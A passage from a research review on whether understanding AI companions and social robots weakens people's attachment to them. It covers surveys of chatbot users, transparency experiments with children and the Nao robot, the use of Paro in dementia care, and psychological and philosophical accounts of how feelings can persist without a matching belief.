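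### Studies of people who talk to companions

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 US users of Replika or Character.AI about their own companions in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They proposed that a bond develops in four steps. First, the user sees traits in the companion, such as intelligence or an ability to plan. This produces a parasocial experience, a one-sided sense of being with someone, like the one television viewers can have with a presenter. The user then becomes more engaged and discloses more. Finally, this leads to attachment and signs of dependence, such as restlessness when the companion is unavailable.

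The researchers tested 840 versions of this chain, using different measures for each step. All were statistically significant except those that included one measure of disclosure. Such uniform results call for caution, because users who are fond of a companion may rate it highly on almost any question. A further analysis is more informative because it compared the measures at each step while holding the others constant. Agency was the only trait that consistently predicted the parasocial experience, and engagement was the consistent predictor of attachment.

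Hwang and colleagues use "mental model" to mean the traits that users see in a companion, and they did not check whether users understood how the companion worked. Two users could give a companion's memory the same high rating, one because she imagines it thinking about her during the day and the other because he knows that software stores notes about him.

Agency here includes memory, planning and communication. If it contributes more to the bond than the capacity to feel does, convincing users that a companion has no feelings might do little to weaken their attachment.

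Hwang and colleagues also had 110 of these users chat once a week with a new, generic chatbot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with brief instructions to listen and respond, and it kept a record of earlier sessions. After the first session, users rated their attachment to it 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale than their attachment to their own companion, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap grew to 0.79 in the second week and shrank to 0.24 by the fourth.

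People are unlikely to have formed a deep bond in one session with a chatbot that had no name or character. The researchers found that users' views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot, and concluded that users carried over their earlier experience. Some of what a questionnaire records as attachment to a particular companion may therefore be a general way of responding to chatbots. Only 84 people remained in the fourth week, and those who left may have cared least about the new chatbot, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

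In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people from a general online panel rather than from existing companion users. They randomly assigned participants to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Of the 183, 155 finished. Compared with the games, chatting had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Chatting was associated with a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

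Among the 78 people who had chatted with Replika, those who had wanted company more on the first day anthropomorphised the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match). Those who anthropomorphised it more reported a greater effect on their dealings with family and friends (0.52) and tended to describe this effect as positive. Anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting such an effect.

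These results do not show that anthropomorphism leads to attachment. The outcome was how people believed the chatbot had affected their other relationships, and someone could report a large effect without being attached to it. Participants were also randomly assigned to chat or not, but their anthropomorphism was not assigned, so the evidence for the causal chain is still correlational. Even among the word-game players, those who attributed more mental states to the games reported larger effects on their social lives (0.33). This may simply be because people who give high ratings on one question also give high ratings on others.

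Guingrich and Graziano did not test what participants knew about chatbots. The closest thing they measured was affinity for technology, which a person can have without understanding the technology. Affinity was not among the significant predictors of anthropomorphism that they reported.

### Surveys that ask about both literacy and feelings

Two surveys of chatbot users measured both AI literacy and emotional bonds, although in both, users rated their own literacy. For *Digital Companionship* (2026), Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They also interviewed 15 users of each chatbot.

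Their results fit the hypothesis in direction, but the difference in AI literacy is too small to explain the difference in love by itself. Replika users reported much more love for their chatbot than ChatGPT users did, and they rated their own AI literacy slightly lower (5.13 against 5.43). The gap in love was 1.31 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ), while the gap in literacy was only 0.31. For literacy alone to explain the gap in love, a difference of one standard deviation in literacy would have to change love by more than four standard deviations, which is far more than any single trait could plausibly do.

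Even the small gap in literacy may have little to do with understanding. The questionnaire included the statement "I can use AI products to improve my work efficiency", and people who use a chatbot mostly for work are more likely to agree with that than those who use one mostly for company. The ChatGPT users were also younger, better educated and better paid. Manoli and colleagues used literacy only as a control when they studied whether users' views of one chatbot extend to AI in general. They did not report whether Replika users with lower literacy felt more love than other Replika users. In the interviews, some users described deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities, so people can become attached to a chatbot without mistaking it for a person.

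In *Seeking With Sentiment*, Zhang and Sreepada (2026) studied a larger sample, 900 US adults who used generative AI at least twice a week. Participants rated their emotional connection to it on four scales, including one from "no emotional bond" to "strong emotional bond". The average was 2.73 out of 7, so most people were not strongly attached. Participants also rated 12 statements about their AI literacy, many about their skill in using AI products.

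The researchers found that more attached people trusted AI more, and that this link was weaker among people who rated their literacy highly. For each extra point of attachment, trust was 0.35 points higher among people with low self-rated literacy and 0.27 points higher among those with high self-ratings. This may mean that people who feel knowledgeable base their trust a little less on their feelings.

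Some effects of attachment were stronger, though, among people who rated their literacy high. Apart from the path through trust, each extra point of attachment went with 0.25 points more political information-seeking in this group, compared with 0.13 points among people with low literacy. The pattern for health information was similar. Zhang and Sreepada suggest that people with low literacy may be more hesitant or less skilled in using AI for complex topics.

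None of this shows whether people with low literacy are more attached in the first place. Zhang and Sreepada had measurements of both literacy and attachment for all 900 people but did not report how the two were related. They treated attachment only as a possible cause of trust and information-seeking, never as a possible result of literacy.

Other recent work has a similar gap. *Addicted to AI?*, a study of trainee teachers, proposes that attachment to AI increases dependency and that perceived AI literacy reduces it. These are hypotheses about two separate influences on dependency, and neither concerns an effect of literacy on attachment. Researchers who study dependence have also reached mixed results on literacy:

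- In *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, dependence on AI went with using it for escape, social contact and entertainment, but less so among students who rated their literacy highly.
- In *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, literacy made no significant difference to the link between anxiety about AI and dependence on it.

Dependence is a different outcome from attachment, since a student may be unable to write an essay without a chatbot and not care which one it is. Researchers seem to have rarely studied knowledge and emotional bonds together. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of problematic AI use, lists six studies of psychological and emotional dependence, only one of which dealt with technical savviness. That study related savviness to patterns of reliance and to people's emotional reactions when the technology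 was absent.

Researchers also define attachment in different ways. Zhang and Sreepada's four scales measure a sense of connection, but not whether a person seeks comfort from the chatbot or suffers when it is unavailable. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet applied attachment theory systematically to AI companions. Two surveys could therefore produce conflicting results on how knowledge relates to attachment because they measured different kinds of bond.

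### How heavy use could hide the effect of knowledge

Even a survey that did compare literacy with attachment could give the wrong answer, because time spent with a chatbot may affect both. The following example is invented to show how this could happen. Suppose that researchers score use, knowledge and attachment on numerical scales, and that these two equations hold:

attachment = 2 + 0.5 × use − 0.3 × knowledge

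average knowledge = 1 + 0.8 × use

According to the first equation, use increases attachment and knowledge reduces it. According to the second, people who use the chatbot more tend to know more about it, perhaps because they read forums or notice its mistakes. The average user at each level of use would then look like this:

| Use | Average knowledge | Average attachment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.22 |
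| 5 | 5.0 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 7.4 | 3.78 |

In this example, learning about chatbots makes people less attached to them. If two people both have a use score of 5, the one with a knowledge score of 3 has an attachment score of 3.6, while the one with a knowledge score of 7 has an attachment score of 2.4. But heavy users both know more and are more attached, so a researcher who looked only at the last two columns might conclude that learning about chatbots makes people fonder of them.

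Statisticians call this confounding. Substituting the second equation into the first shows where it comes from. Average attachment equals 1.7 + 0.26 × use, because each extra unit of use raises attachment by 0.5 directly and lowers it by only 0.24 through the knowledge that comes with use.

The trend reverses only if use and knowledge are closely related. In practice, people with the same use would differ in what they know, and these differences would reveal some of the true effect. With the numbers above, attachment rises with knowledge overall only if use accounts for more than 48% of the variation in knowledge. If use accounted for 24%, the researcher would estimate that each unit of knowledge lowers attachment by 0.15, which is half the true effect. Moderate confounding could therefore make a real effect look negligible without reversing its sign.

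It is also uncertain whether heavy users know more. They probably know more about the product and rate their own literacy higher, since both tend to grow with experience of an app. But among the 401 online workers whom Tully and colleagues tested, more frequent users of AI tools scored lower. If heavy users know less and use increases attachment, confounding would work in the other direction, and people who know less would be more attached even if knowledge had no effect on attachment. Researchers would need to know which pattern holds among companion users before they could interpret a simple correlation between knowledge and attachment.

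Comparing people with the same amount of use would solve the problem in the invented example, but it might not in reality. People who are attached to a companion probably talk to it more. If knowledge made someone less attached and she chatted less as a result, comparing her only with people who chat equally little would miss part of the effect. It would be more reliable to follow new users over time, or to teach a randomly chosen group about the companion and measure their attachment later.

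### Loneliness, use and design compared with knowledge

Researchers have tested several other explanations of attachment more often than they have tested knowledge, and the most familiar is loneliness. *Generative Confidants* (2026) cites several studies in which lonelier people seemed to be more attached to AI companions. In *Attachment to Artificial Intelligence*, Kasturiratna and Hartanto (2026) developed an attachment scale with 1,259 people in Singapore and the US. People who scored higher on it tended to be lonelier and more socially anxious, but they also tended to have higher positive wellbeing.

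The link with loneliness looks much weaker in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, in which Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups by how they related to it. Group membership accounted for only 4% of the variation in loneliness, which was lowest among people with the closest bonds and highest among those with the most distant relationships. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users were lonelier than ChatGPT users by 0.30 standard deviations, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Guingrich and Graziano found that loneliness on the first day did not predict who would anthropomorphise Replika, but wanting company did, so wanting company at a particular moment may matter more than being lonely in general.

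Sahandi and Banks also found that users who saw more of a mind in their AI companion tended to feel closer to it, but the closest users as a group did not firmly believe that it had feelings. On a seven-point scale of how much the AI can feel, the closest group averaged 3.94, just below the midpoint, and the most distant group averaged 1.13. A lesson that corrected false beliefs about the AI's feelings would therefore have limited room to change most of the closest users' bonds, though its effect might differ for the minority who are convinced.

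How people relate to others seems to predict their attachment to AI fairly strongly. Cheng and Yu (2026) reported in *Ergonomics* that people with more attachment anxiety were more attached to AI (a standardised coefficient of 0.44), while those who avoid closeness were less attached (−0.53). Anthropomorphism was the strongest predictor in their study. Knowledge could still matter indirectly if it reduced anthropomorphism, but the machine video in Chen and colleagues' experiment did not reduce mind attribution.

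The effect of use on attachment is hard to assess. Hwang and colleagues found that "engagement" consistently predicted attachment, but their measure covers users' mental and emotional involvement in the conversation rather than hours of use, and that involvement is close to attachment itself. Cause and effect could also run either way, as with Colombatto and Fleming's finding about frequent users and consciousness. Only an experiment that varied how much people chatted and then measured their attachment could settle the direction. Guingrich and Graziano did assign people to chat, but their main outcomes concerned participants' relationships with other humans.

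Attachment appears to depend a good deal on the chatbot's character, or at least on how users perceive it. Freire and colleagues describe research in which users who saw a companion as more human and more personalised were more attached to it, partly because they trusted it more and felt more in control. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, reports that feeling understood and validated tends to drive closeness to a chatbot. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, perceived emotional support was the strongest predictor of attachment in a survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. About a fifth of them named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets.

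In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, whether someone used Replika or ChatGPT accounts for about 30% of the variation in love for the chatbot, but only about 2% of the variation in self-rated literacy and about 2% of the variation in loneliness. These are rough estimates from a standard conversion of the survey's figures. The 30% cannot all be due to design, because people who want a romantic partner are more likely to choose Replika. Hwang and colleagues' generic chatbot also received fairly high attachment ratings without any special companion features, though from people who already had a companion elsewhere.

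The evidence that loneliness, personality and design affect attachment is therefore stronger than the evidence that knowledge does, but this is partly because researchers have looked for those effects. The findings of these studies are compatible with knowledge having a small effect on attachment or none. The studies also measure literacy about AI in general, so even comparing those scores directly with attachment would not show how knowledge of a particular product affects it.

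## What happens when people are told what a companion robot is

Caroline van Straten and her colleagues at the University of Amsterdam let children meet a talking robot and told only some of them, chosen at random, the facts about it. This kind of experiment is missing for chatbots.

### Three experiments with children

*Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) reports the first experiment, with 144 children aged 8 to 9 at Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An assistant controlled it from a distance, which most of the children did not notice.

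An experimenter sat beside the child and interrupted 14 times. She talked to half the children about something unrelated, such as the creatures in fairy tales, and explained to the other half what the robot lacked. For example, after Nao asked for the child's favourite colour, she said that robots have no favourite things because machines don't like or dislike anything. She also turned Nao to face the wrong way and pointed out that it carried on without noticing. Nao's lines were identical for both groups, and the experimenter's remarks had almost the same number of words.

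A different assistant then asked each child how much various statements applied, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Statements about closeness included "Nao is a friend", and statements about trust included "I feel that Nao is honest".

| What the children rated | Unrelated remarks | Facts about the robot | Share of the variation that the facts account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nao can think, choose and have emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 | 69% |
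| Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 32% |
| Nao is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 | 26% |
| Talking to Nao felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 3% |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | 8% |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | 1% (not significant) |

Telling children facts about the robot Nao changed what they believed about it far more than how close they felt to it. A small effect on closeness remains possible, because the published averages are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 0.1.

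Some of the large change in belief may come from children repeating what the experimenter said. She had told them that robots can't think on their own, and the children then answered a question about whether Nao could think for itself. A more general question produced a smaller difference. On a nine-point line from human (1) to machine (9), children who had heard the facts placed Nao at 6.00 on average, only one point past the middle even after 14 corrections. The other children placed it at 5.03.

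The fall in trust also has several possible explanations. Van Straten and colleagues suggest that children may have thought Nao was less honest and well-meaning in general, or may have felt that it had withheld the information the experimenter gave them. Watching it fail at simple tasks could also have lowered their trust.

The second experiment, *The wizard and I* (2022), divided 168 children aged 7 to 10 into four groups. The researchers either revealed or concealed that a person, whom robot researchers call the wizard, was controlling Nao, and Nao either did or did not describe itself. Revealing the operator made the robot seem less autonomous and less human. Nao's self-description made it seem less similar to the child. Neither changed how close the children felt to the robot, how much they trusted it or how alive it seemed to them.

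In the third experiment, *Transparent robots* (2023), the robot itself told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those children felt less close to it and trusted it less than the others did. In a mediation analysis, the fact that they anthropomorphized the robot less helped explain both effects, and the fact that they saw it as less similar to themselves helped explain the lower closeness.

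This is the best evidence so far that knowledge affects belief and belief affects feeling, though the evidence for the second link is weaker because it is correlational. A child who found the robot dull after its disclosure might have rated it as both less human and less of a friend, without one judgment causing the other.

The first experiment also gives some reason to doubt that explanation. Children's belief in the robot's human abilities fell by almost three standard deviations, while closeness fell by about 0.2. If closeness depended heavily on anthropomorphism, it should have fallen much further, unless many children were just repeating what the experimenter had said.

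### Why closeness fell in only one experiment

Sample size alone could explain the different results. If being told the facts lowers closeness by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest effect, a study of 144 children would detect this a little over 40% of the time and a study of 276 children about 70% of the time, assuming two equal groups and the usual threshold for significance. It would therefore be unsurprising for one study to detect the effect and the other to miss it, even if it were present in both.

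The speaker also changed between the two studies. In 2020, van Straten and colleagues had an adult give the explanations because children would find her more credible, and because a robot that explains its own nature seems self-aware. Nao's friendly chat stayed intact between her remarks. In 2023, the robot gave the disclaimers itself as part of the chat, which may have made it less pleasant company. The 2023 result also counts against the idea that trust falls only because a robot seems to withhold something, since children trusted this robot less even though it told them the facts.

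A robot's disclaimer can contain a mixed message. In *Can you be my mum?* (2025), participants try to get a robot called Misty to express love. One of its scripted replies begins "I appreciate your care" and then reminds them that it does not feel emotions as humans do. A listener could take the thanks more seriously than the correction. The robot's appearance may also matter. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, an October 2026 experiment on how much an artificial agent reveals about itself, found that the same words could help or harm the agent's relationship with people, depending on how human it looked.

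What the explanation says probably matters more. Van Straten and colleagues review three earlier studies in which information about a robot barely changed how children saw it. Researchers had explained its technology and let children control it, shown them someone programming it, or introduced it as a machine instead of a friend. Van Straten and colleagues point out that these studies stressed that the robot was mechanical, whereas the experimenter in their own Amsterdam study told children which mental capacities it lacked. Children can believe both that people built a robot and that it has a mind, so explaining how it works leaves them to work out for themselves whether it has one.

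Revealing that a person controls the robot is different, because it tells the child that a mind is involved. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, participants who heard that a person was controlling a robot rated it as more human, friendly and caring than did those who thought it acted alone. The researchers suggest that these participants were describing the operator rather than the robot. Children in *The wizard and I* anthropomorphized the robot less when they knew about the operator, so this explanation does not fully apply to them. It may still help explain why they continued to feel close to the robot, since a child can enjoy talking to someone through it.

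None of the three experiments gave children product knowledge, and all of them measured closeness after a single meeting. In the 2020 experiment, children rated their closeness to Nao at an average of 3.82 out of 5 after 12 minutes, which suggests that the scale captured a friendly first impression. It did not measure whether they would turn to Nao for comfort or suffer if it went away. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) criticises robot research in general for treating liking, trust or continued use as attachment. First impressions of robots also often fade. According to *Children and social robots*, a doctoral thesis, slightly fewer than 30% of children used a robot consistently over eight weeks, despite their early enthusiasm. An explanation might have more effect once the novelty has gone, or less effect once a child has a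 shared history with the robot, and a 12-minute meeting is too short to show which.

### Hearing about a robot before meeting it

In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed 95 US children aged 6 to 9 pictures of four Nao robots instead of having them meet a robot. The pictured robots differed only in colour. They told the children that one could understand things, one could feel emotions, one could feel hunger and pain, and one could do none of these. Each child rated all four.

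On a scale from 0 to 3, children's wish to be friends averaged 1.19 for the robot with no capacities and between 2.17 and 2.38 for the others. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi repeated the study with 96 children, this time also stating what each robot could not do and checking that the children had understood. The gap was smaller, with an average of 1.27 for the robot with no capacities and between 1.75 and 2.03 for the others.

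What children hear can therefore affect whether they want a robot as a friend. The size of the difference in preference should be interpreted cautiously, because the children compared the robots side by side and nobody rated a robot without hearing about its abilities. Hearing that a robot had no mind may have put them off, or the claims about the other robots may have attracted them. The second explanation is worth considering because only the companion video changed mind attribution in Chen and colleagues' experiment with adults.

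A robot could be appealing without having feelings. In the repeat, the robot that could think but not feel scored 2.03 for friendship, and the one that could feel but not think scored 1.98, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Like Hwang and colleagues' finding about agency in chatbots, this suggests that telling a child only that a robot has no feelings might leave much of its appeal intact.

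### People who know their robots well

Soldiers who operate bomb-disposal robots learn what their machines are through daily work. For doctoral research completed at the University of Washington in 2013, Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US military personnel trained in explosive ordnance disposal. They steered their robots by remote control, so they knew the machines didn't move on their own, and they described them as tools. Yet some named their robots or spoke of them as having personalities, and some reported anger or sadness when an explosion destroyed one.

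These interviews are a strong counterexample to the idea that people must misunderstand how a machine works to have such feelings. They are much weaker evidence on whether knowledge weakens the feelings, since Carpenter did not compare the operators with people who knew less. The setting alone could also produce emotion. A bomb-disposal robot does dangerous work that a person would otherwise do, and losing it may remind the team of that danger or leave them more exposed to it. Also, a few operators' sadness over a destroyed robot is not attachment in the full sense.

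Studies of robots in homes come closer to companionship. *The robot that stayed* reports on 19 families who still had Luka, a robot that reads children's books aloud, after they had stopped using it regularly. Twelve of the families described the robot as part of their emotional world. One mother called it the closest thing to a pet in the house. Nine-year-old Lucas compared it to a little brother: "I know he's a robot, but I would feel sad if he was gone." He was apparently comfortable being attached to something he knew was a robot. However, families who have kept a robot for years are more likely than others to be fond of it, so the proportion of twelve in nineteen can't be generalized to everyone who buys one.

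Knowing that a robot is artificial does put some people off. In *"Cute Companion" or "Awful Thing"*, a November 2026 study of attitudes to robot pets, 46% of respondents said that the robots' artificial, programmed nature made them unsuitable, unworthy or uninteresting. The other 54% were already receptive or thought that improvements could make such robots suitable. Respondents judged the robots from pictures and sound, without having lived with them. Knowing that a robot is artificial may have more influence on whether people accept it than on how they feel after years with it. The families with Luka and the owners who mourned Sony's robot dog Aibo fit this idea, but they may have been receptive from the start.

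People's feelings about a robot may also reflect what it lets them do. *Living with a robot at home* describes Canadian residents who used a robot for video visits with other people. When the researchers removed it, one said, "I have a friend and he left", and added that he had liked seeing people through the robot. Another did not mind because he could still phone his family from his bedside. Learning how the robot worked would not have replaced the visits for the first man.

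### Paro and users who may forget the explanation

Paro is a white, furry robot in the shape of a baby harp seal. It moves and cries when someone strokes it or speaks to it. The Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata developed it, and care homes use it with people who have dementia. A resident may understand at breakfast that Paro is a machine but ask in the afternoon whether anyone has fed it. Staff can tell such a resident what Paro is, but they can't close the knowledge gap for long.

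In their 2006 paper *In the Hands of Machines?*, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow made the best-known case against robot companions in elderly care. They argued that a robot cannot care about anyone, so people who feel cared for by one are mistaken. They held that people want real friends and real care, and that a pleasant false belief that they have them is not a substitute. In an earlier paper on robot pets, Robert Sparrow had argued that people have a weak duty to see the world as it is. On this view, makers and carers do wrong when they comfort people by encouraging an illusion.

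The argument depends on the empirical claim that the comfort requires the illusion. The Amsterdam research offers some evidence on this for children. When she finished her doctorate in 2021, van Straten told the University of Amsterdam that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the technology, so the benefits may be available without deceiving them. The fall in closeness in the 2023 experiment makes that conclusion less certain. CORDIS's *Future friends?*, a summary of the wider project for the European Commission, states that openness about a robot's machine status can reduce both trust and the sense of friendship. A weaker friendship could still be worth having, and the experiments did not measure whether children were better off with the robot.

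Defenders of Paro often reply that it helps, which Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested in a trial published in 2017 with 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Some residents received Paro, some the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some their usual care. Residents given the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than those given the switched-off one. The working seal did better than usual care on some measures of pleasure and agitation, but no better than the switched-off seal.

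The benefit is real but modest, and much of it may come from having something soft to hold. This weakens the case for making the robot move and cry, the behaviors most likely to suggest a living animal. The worry about deception remains, because someone with dementia might also mistake a motionless toy for an animal. The Sparrows could accept every result of the trial and still object that comfort based on a false belief is worth less than it seems.

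Another reply is that people can consent to the illusion. Someone who knows how a magic show works and buys a ticket anyway has not been wronged, and the same might be true of someone who chooses a robot seal. But a resident with dementia may no longer remember what she agreed to. Carers could ask people early in the illness whether they would want such a robot later, but they may be poor judges of what will comfort them in five years. A relative can give permission, but that doesn't correct any false belief the resident has about the robot. Staff can also go by whether she reaches for Paro or pushes it away, which respects her wishes at the time but doesn't show whether she thinks it is a real seal.

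*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on social robots and informed consent, uses the philosopher John Danaher's distinction between two forms of deception. In superficial state deception, a robot suggests a capacity that it lacks, such as affection. In hidden state deception, it conceals one that it has, such as recording. The paper applies this distinction to a Nao robot used with autistic children and considers hidden state deception more likely to cause harm. It adds that false signs of a social relationship may be especially harmful to children, who can absorb them gradually over many meetings. A similar concern could apply to someone who cannot remember being corrected.

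A robot can mislead people even if, like Paro, it never claims to love them. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) discusses a robot called Pepper that ran an experiment and instructed the participants. Pepper did not profess any emotions, but the framework still classes it as deceptive, partly because its role and its use of "I" and "my" encouraged people to treat it as they would a human leader. By the same reasoning, Paro's cry when someone strokes it can help mislead people even though it contains no words.

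Carers have some control over what they add to that impression. A nurse can introduce Paro each time as a robot seal that moves when someone strokes it. This is true and takes no longer than telling the resident that Paro has missed her. If the resident asks whether it is alive, the nurse can answer honestly and see whether she still wants it on her lap. The resident will then be choosing with knowledge of what Paro is, though her choice may hold only for that afternoon.

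## Why people who know how it works can still become attached

A resident with dementia may forget that Paro is a machine, but nine-year-old Lucas knew what Luka was and still expected to be sad without it. Psychologists and philosophers have described several ways a feeling can arise without a matching belief. Each gives a different reason to expect that telling users more about a companion would or would not weaken their attachment.

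### Being polite to a computer

People may respond to social cues out of habit, before they have considered what is producing them. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people mindlessly applied social rules to computers. In the best known, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to each other. People usually rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them than when a third person does.

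In the 1994 experiment, a desktop computer gave Stanford undergraduates a lesson on American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer on the same machine, while others rated it on an identical machine in another room. Ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other. The students used computers every day and many wrote programs, so they knew what a computer was. The program also gave them little encouragement to treat it as a person, since it called itself "this computer" and never "I".

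If such responses are automatic, explaining how a companion works should not change them. Nass and Byron Reeves claimed to have found these responses in every group they tested, regardless of age or knowledge.

A larger study did not reproduce the politeness result. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the experiment with 132 participants at a Dutch university, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7. (CASA, or "computers are social actors", is Nass's theory.) The original comparison had only ten students in each group. Those groups' average ratings differed by about one and a half standard deviations, while the new study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation, as calculated from the published statistics.

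Heyselaar suggests the effect depends on novelty. A computer that commented on its own performance was unusual in the early 1990s, but not in 2022. Participants in 2022 may also have assumed the two machines shared data, and so been polite on both. If novelty is the explanation, years of ordinary experience can gradually remove the response, even if a short lesson can't. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give far more social cues, so *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) still expects the effect to apply to them.

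People also behave more socially when they believe their partner is human. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, had 130 students discuss by text which items would help them survive in a desert. Everyone received scripted replies, but half thought the replies came from a program and half thought they came from a student next door. Those who believed in the student made an average of 11.9 remarks that were either hostile or about the relationship, such as compliments and personal disclosures, compared with 2.8 among the others. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human.

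These results suggest that people's beliefs have some effect on how they respond. However, the researchers varied whether people thought a human was present, which is a much bigger difference than whether a chatbot user understands next-word prediction. People who thought they were talking to a program still made some social remarks.

The tendency to see intentions in things seems hard to suppress. Reinecke describes a study by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, who showed people a short film of moving geometric shapes and asked them to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as agents that fought, chased or tried to escape. Reinecke argues that language is an especially powerful cue, because even babies who cannot yet speak treat communication as a sign of agency. But attachment takes much more than this, since a viewer can see a triangle as a bully and forget about it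 when the film ends.

### Bonds with people on the radio

The term "parasocial" comes from Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, who used it in 1956 for the bonds that audiences form with radio and television performers. One of their examples was *The Lonesome Gal*, an American radio programme in which a woman spoke to the listener as if he were her sweetheart. Thousands of men wrote to her proposing marriage. Some of the men may have misunderstood the act, but Hwang and colleagues note that media audiences often find such relationships meaningful and intimate even though they are one-sided.

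Knowing how a radio works has no obvious effect on a listener's bond with a performer, but learning that an advertiser wrote her endearments might. If attachment to a companion works in the same way, it should persist despite knowledge of the mechanism but could be weakened by knowledge of the product. Researchers do not seem to have tested this on companion users, so the parasocial account is better at showing that such bonds are possible than at predicting what would weaken them.

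The comparison also has limits. A radio performer has a mind and could love someone, even if she has never heard of this particular listener, whereas a companion replies to its user in particular but may have no feelings at all. Hwang and colleagues point out that this ability to reply makes users more likely to respond socially. When a television viewer speaks to the presenter, the lack of an answer reminds him that the relationship is one-sided, but a companion answers its user every time.

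### Anna Karenina and the glass walkway

Readers also have feelings for fictional characters, whom they know to have no minds at all. In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Colin Radford asked how people can be moved by the fate of Anna Karenina. He saw a conflict between three claims that each seem true:

- Readers pity Anna Karenina.
- People can pity someone only if they believe that she exists and suffers.
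- Readers do not believe that Anna Karenina exists.

Radford accepted all three claims and concluded that people's responses to fiction are natural but incoherent. Kendall Walton, another philosopher, questioned the first, arguing that the reader's feeling is part of a game of make-believe and not literally pity. Many others reject the second and hold that vividly imagining someone's suffering is enough for real pity.

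The same puzzle arises when a woman feels tenderness towards a companion that she believes has no feelings. If her tenderness never depended on believing that it has feelings, telling her that it has none will not remove the basis for her tenderness, just as telling a tearful reader that Tolstoy made the story up would not remove the reason for the tears.

Tamar Gendler gave a more general account in 2008, when she introduced the term "alief" for an automatic or habitual response to how things appear, which can conflict with what a person believes. One of her examples is a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it will hold them, or they would not step onto it, but many still tremble. Similarly, a user who reads "I missed you" may feel welcomed back even though she believes nobody was waiting for her.

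Beliefs usually respond to evidence, whereas aliefs change mainly through habit or a change in what a person perceives. More facts about the strength of the glass walkway may not steady a visitor's legs, but crossing it every day probably will. On this account, a lesson about language models could correct a user's beliefs without changing her feelings. Her feelings could cool after many conversations in which the companion's replies plainly miss the point, even if she learns nothing about how it works.

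Van Straten and colleagues' first experiment with the robot Nao fits Gendler's account well, because belief changed but closeness hardly did. The account can also explain why closeness fell in their third experiment, because the children heard the disclaimers from the robot itself. But since the account can explain both results, neither gives it much support.

PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots* describes some users who project feelings onto a bot while knowing that it is not conscious, and others who willingly suspend disbelief, as readers of fiction do, to enjoy the exchange. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin calls such attributions of mind "ironic" because the person does not mean them literally. "Unironic" attributions are ones the person would endorse on reflection. Shevlin doubts that users can keep up an ironic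 attitude towards products designed to invite an unironic one.

Shevlin also cites a survey of more than 3,000 people across seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. People like these have more misconceptions for information to correct than someone who has treated the companion as a character all along.

### Being answered well

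A companion may also be rewarding simply because it replies attentively. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025) applies a model from research on human relationships, in which closeness grows when one person reveals something personal and the other's response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. Psychologists call this feeling perceived responsiveness. It depends on how the reply comes across, so a user may feel it without having any theory about what produced the reply.

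*Can humans feel connected to AI?* (Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this idea, which Dolan describes in more detail. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted with a chatbot for eight minutes about anything they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot warm and empathetic for one group and factual for another, while a third group got its default style. People felt closer to the warm version than to either of the others and had a stronger sense of belonging after using it. Results for the default and factual versions were about the same.

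The second experiment, with 158 people, compared small talk with personal questions from an exercise researchers use to bring strangers closer. The personal questions increased closeness only indirectly. They led people to reveal more about themselves. Those who revealed more found the chatbot more responsive, and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it.

People in the first experiment also thought the warm chatbot was more capable of emotion, which may have contributed to the closeness, so these results do not show that a good reply is enough without any belief in a mind behind it. Folk, Yu and Dunn come nearer to separating the effects of the reply and the belief in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* They had 801 people share good news with a supportive or less supportive partner, which they believed to be either a human or a chatbot. How people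 felt afterwards depended on the partner's style of response but not on whether they thought it was human.

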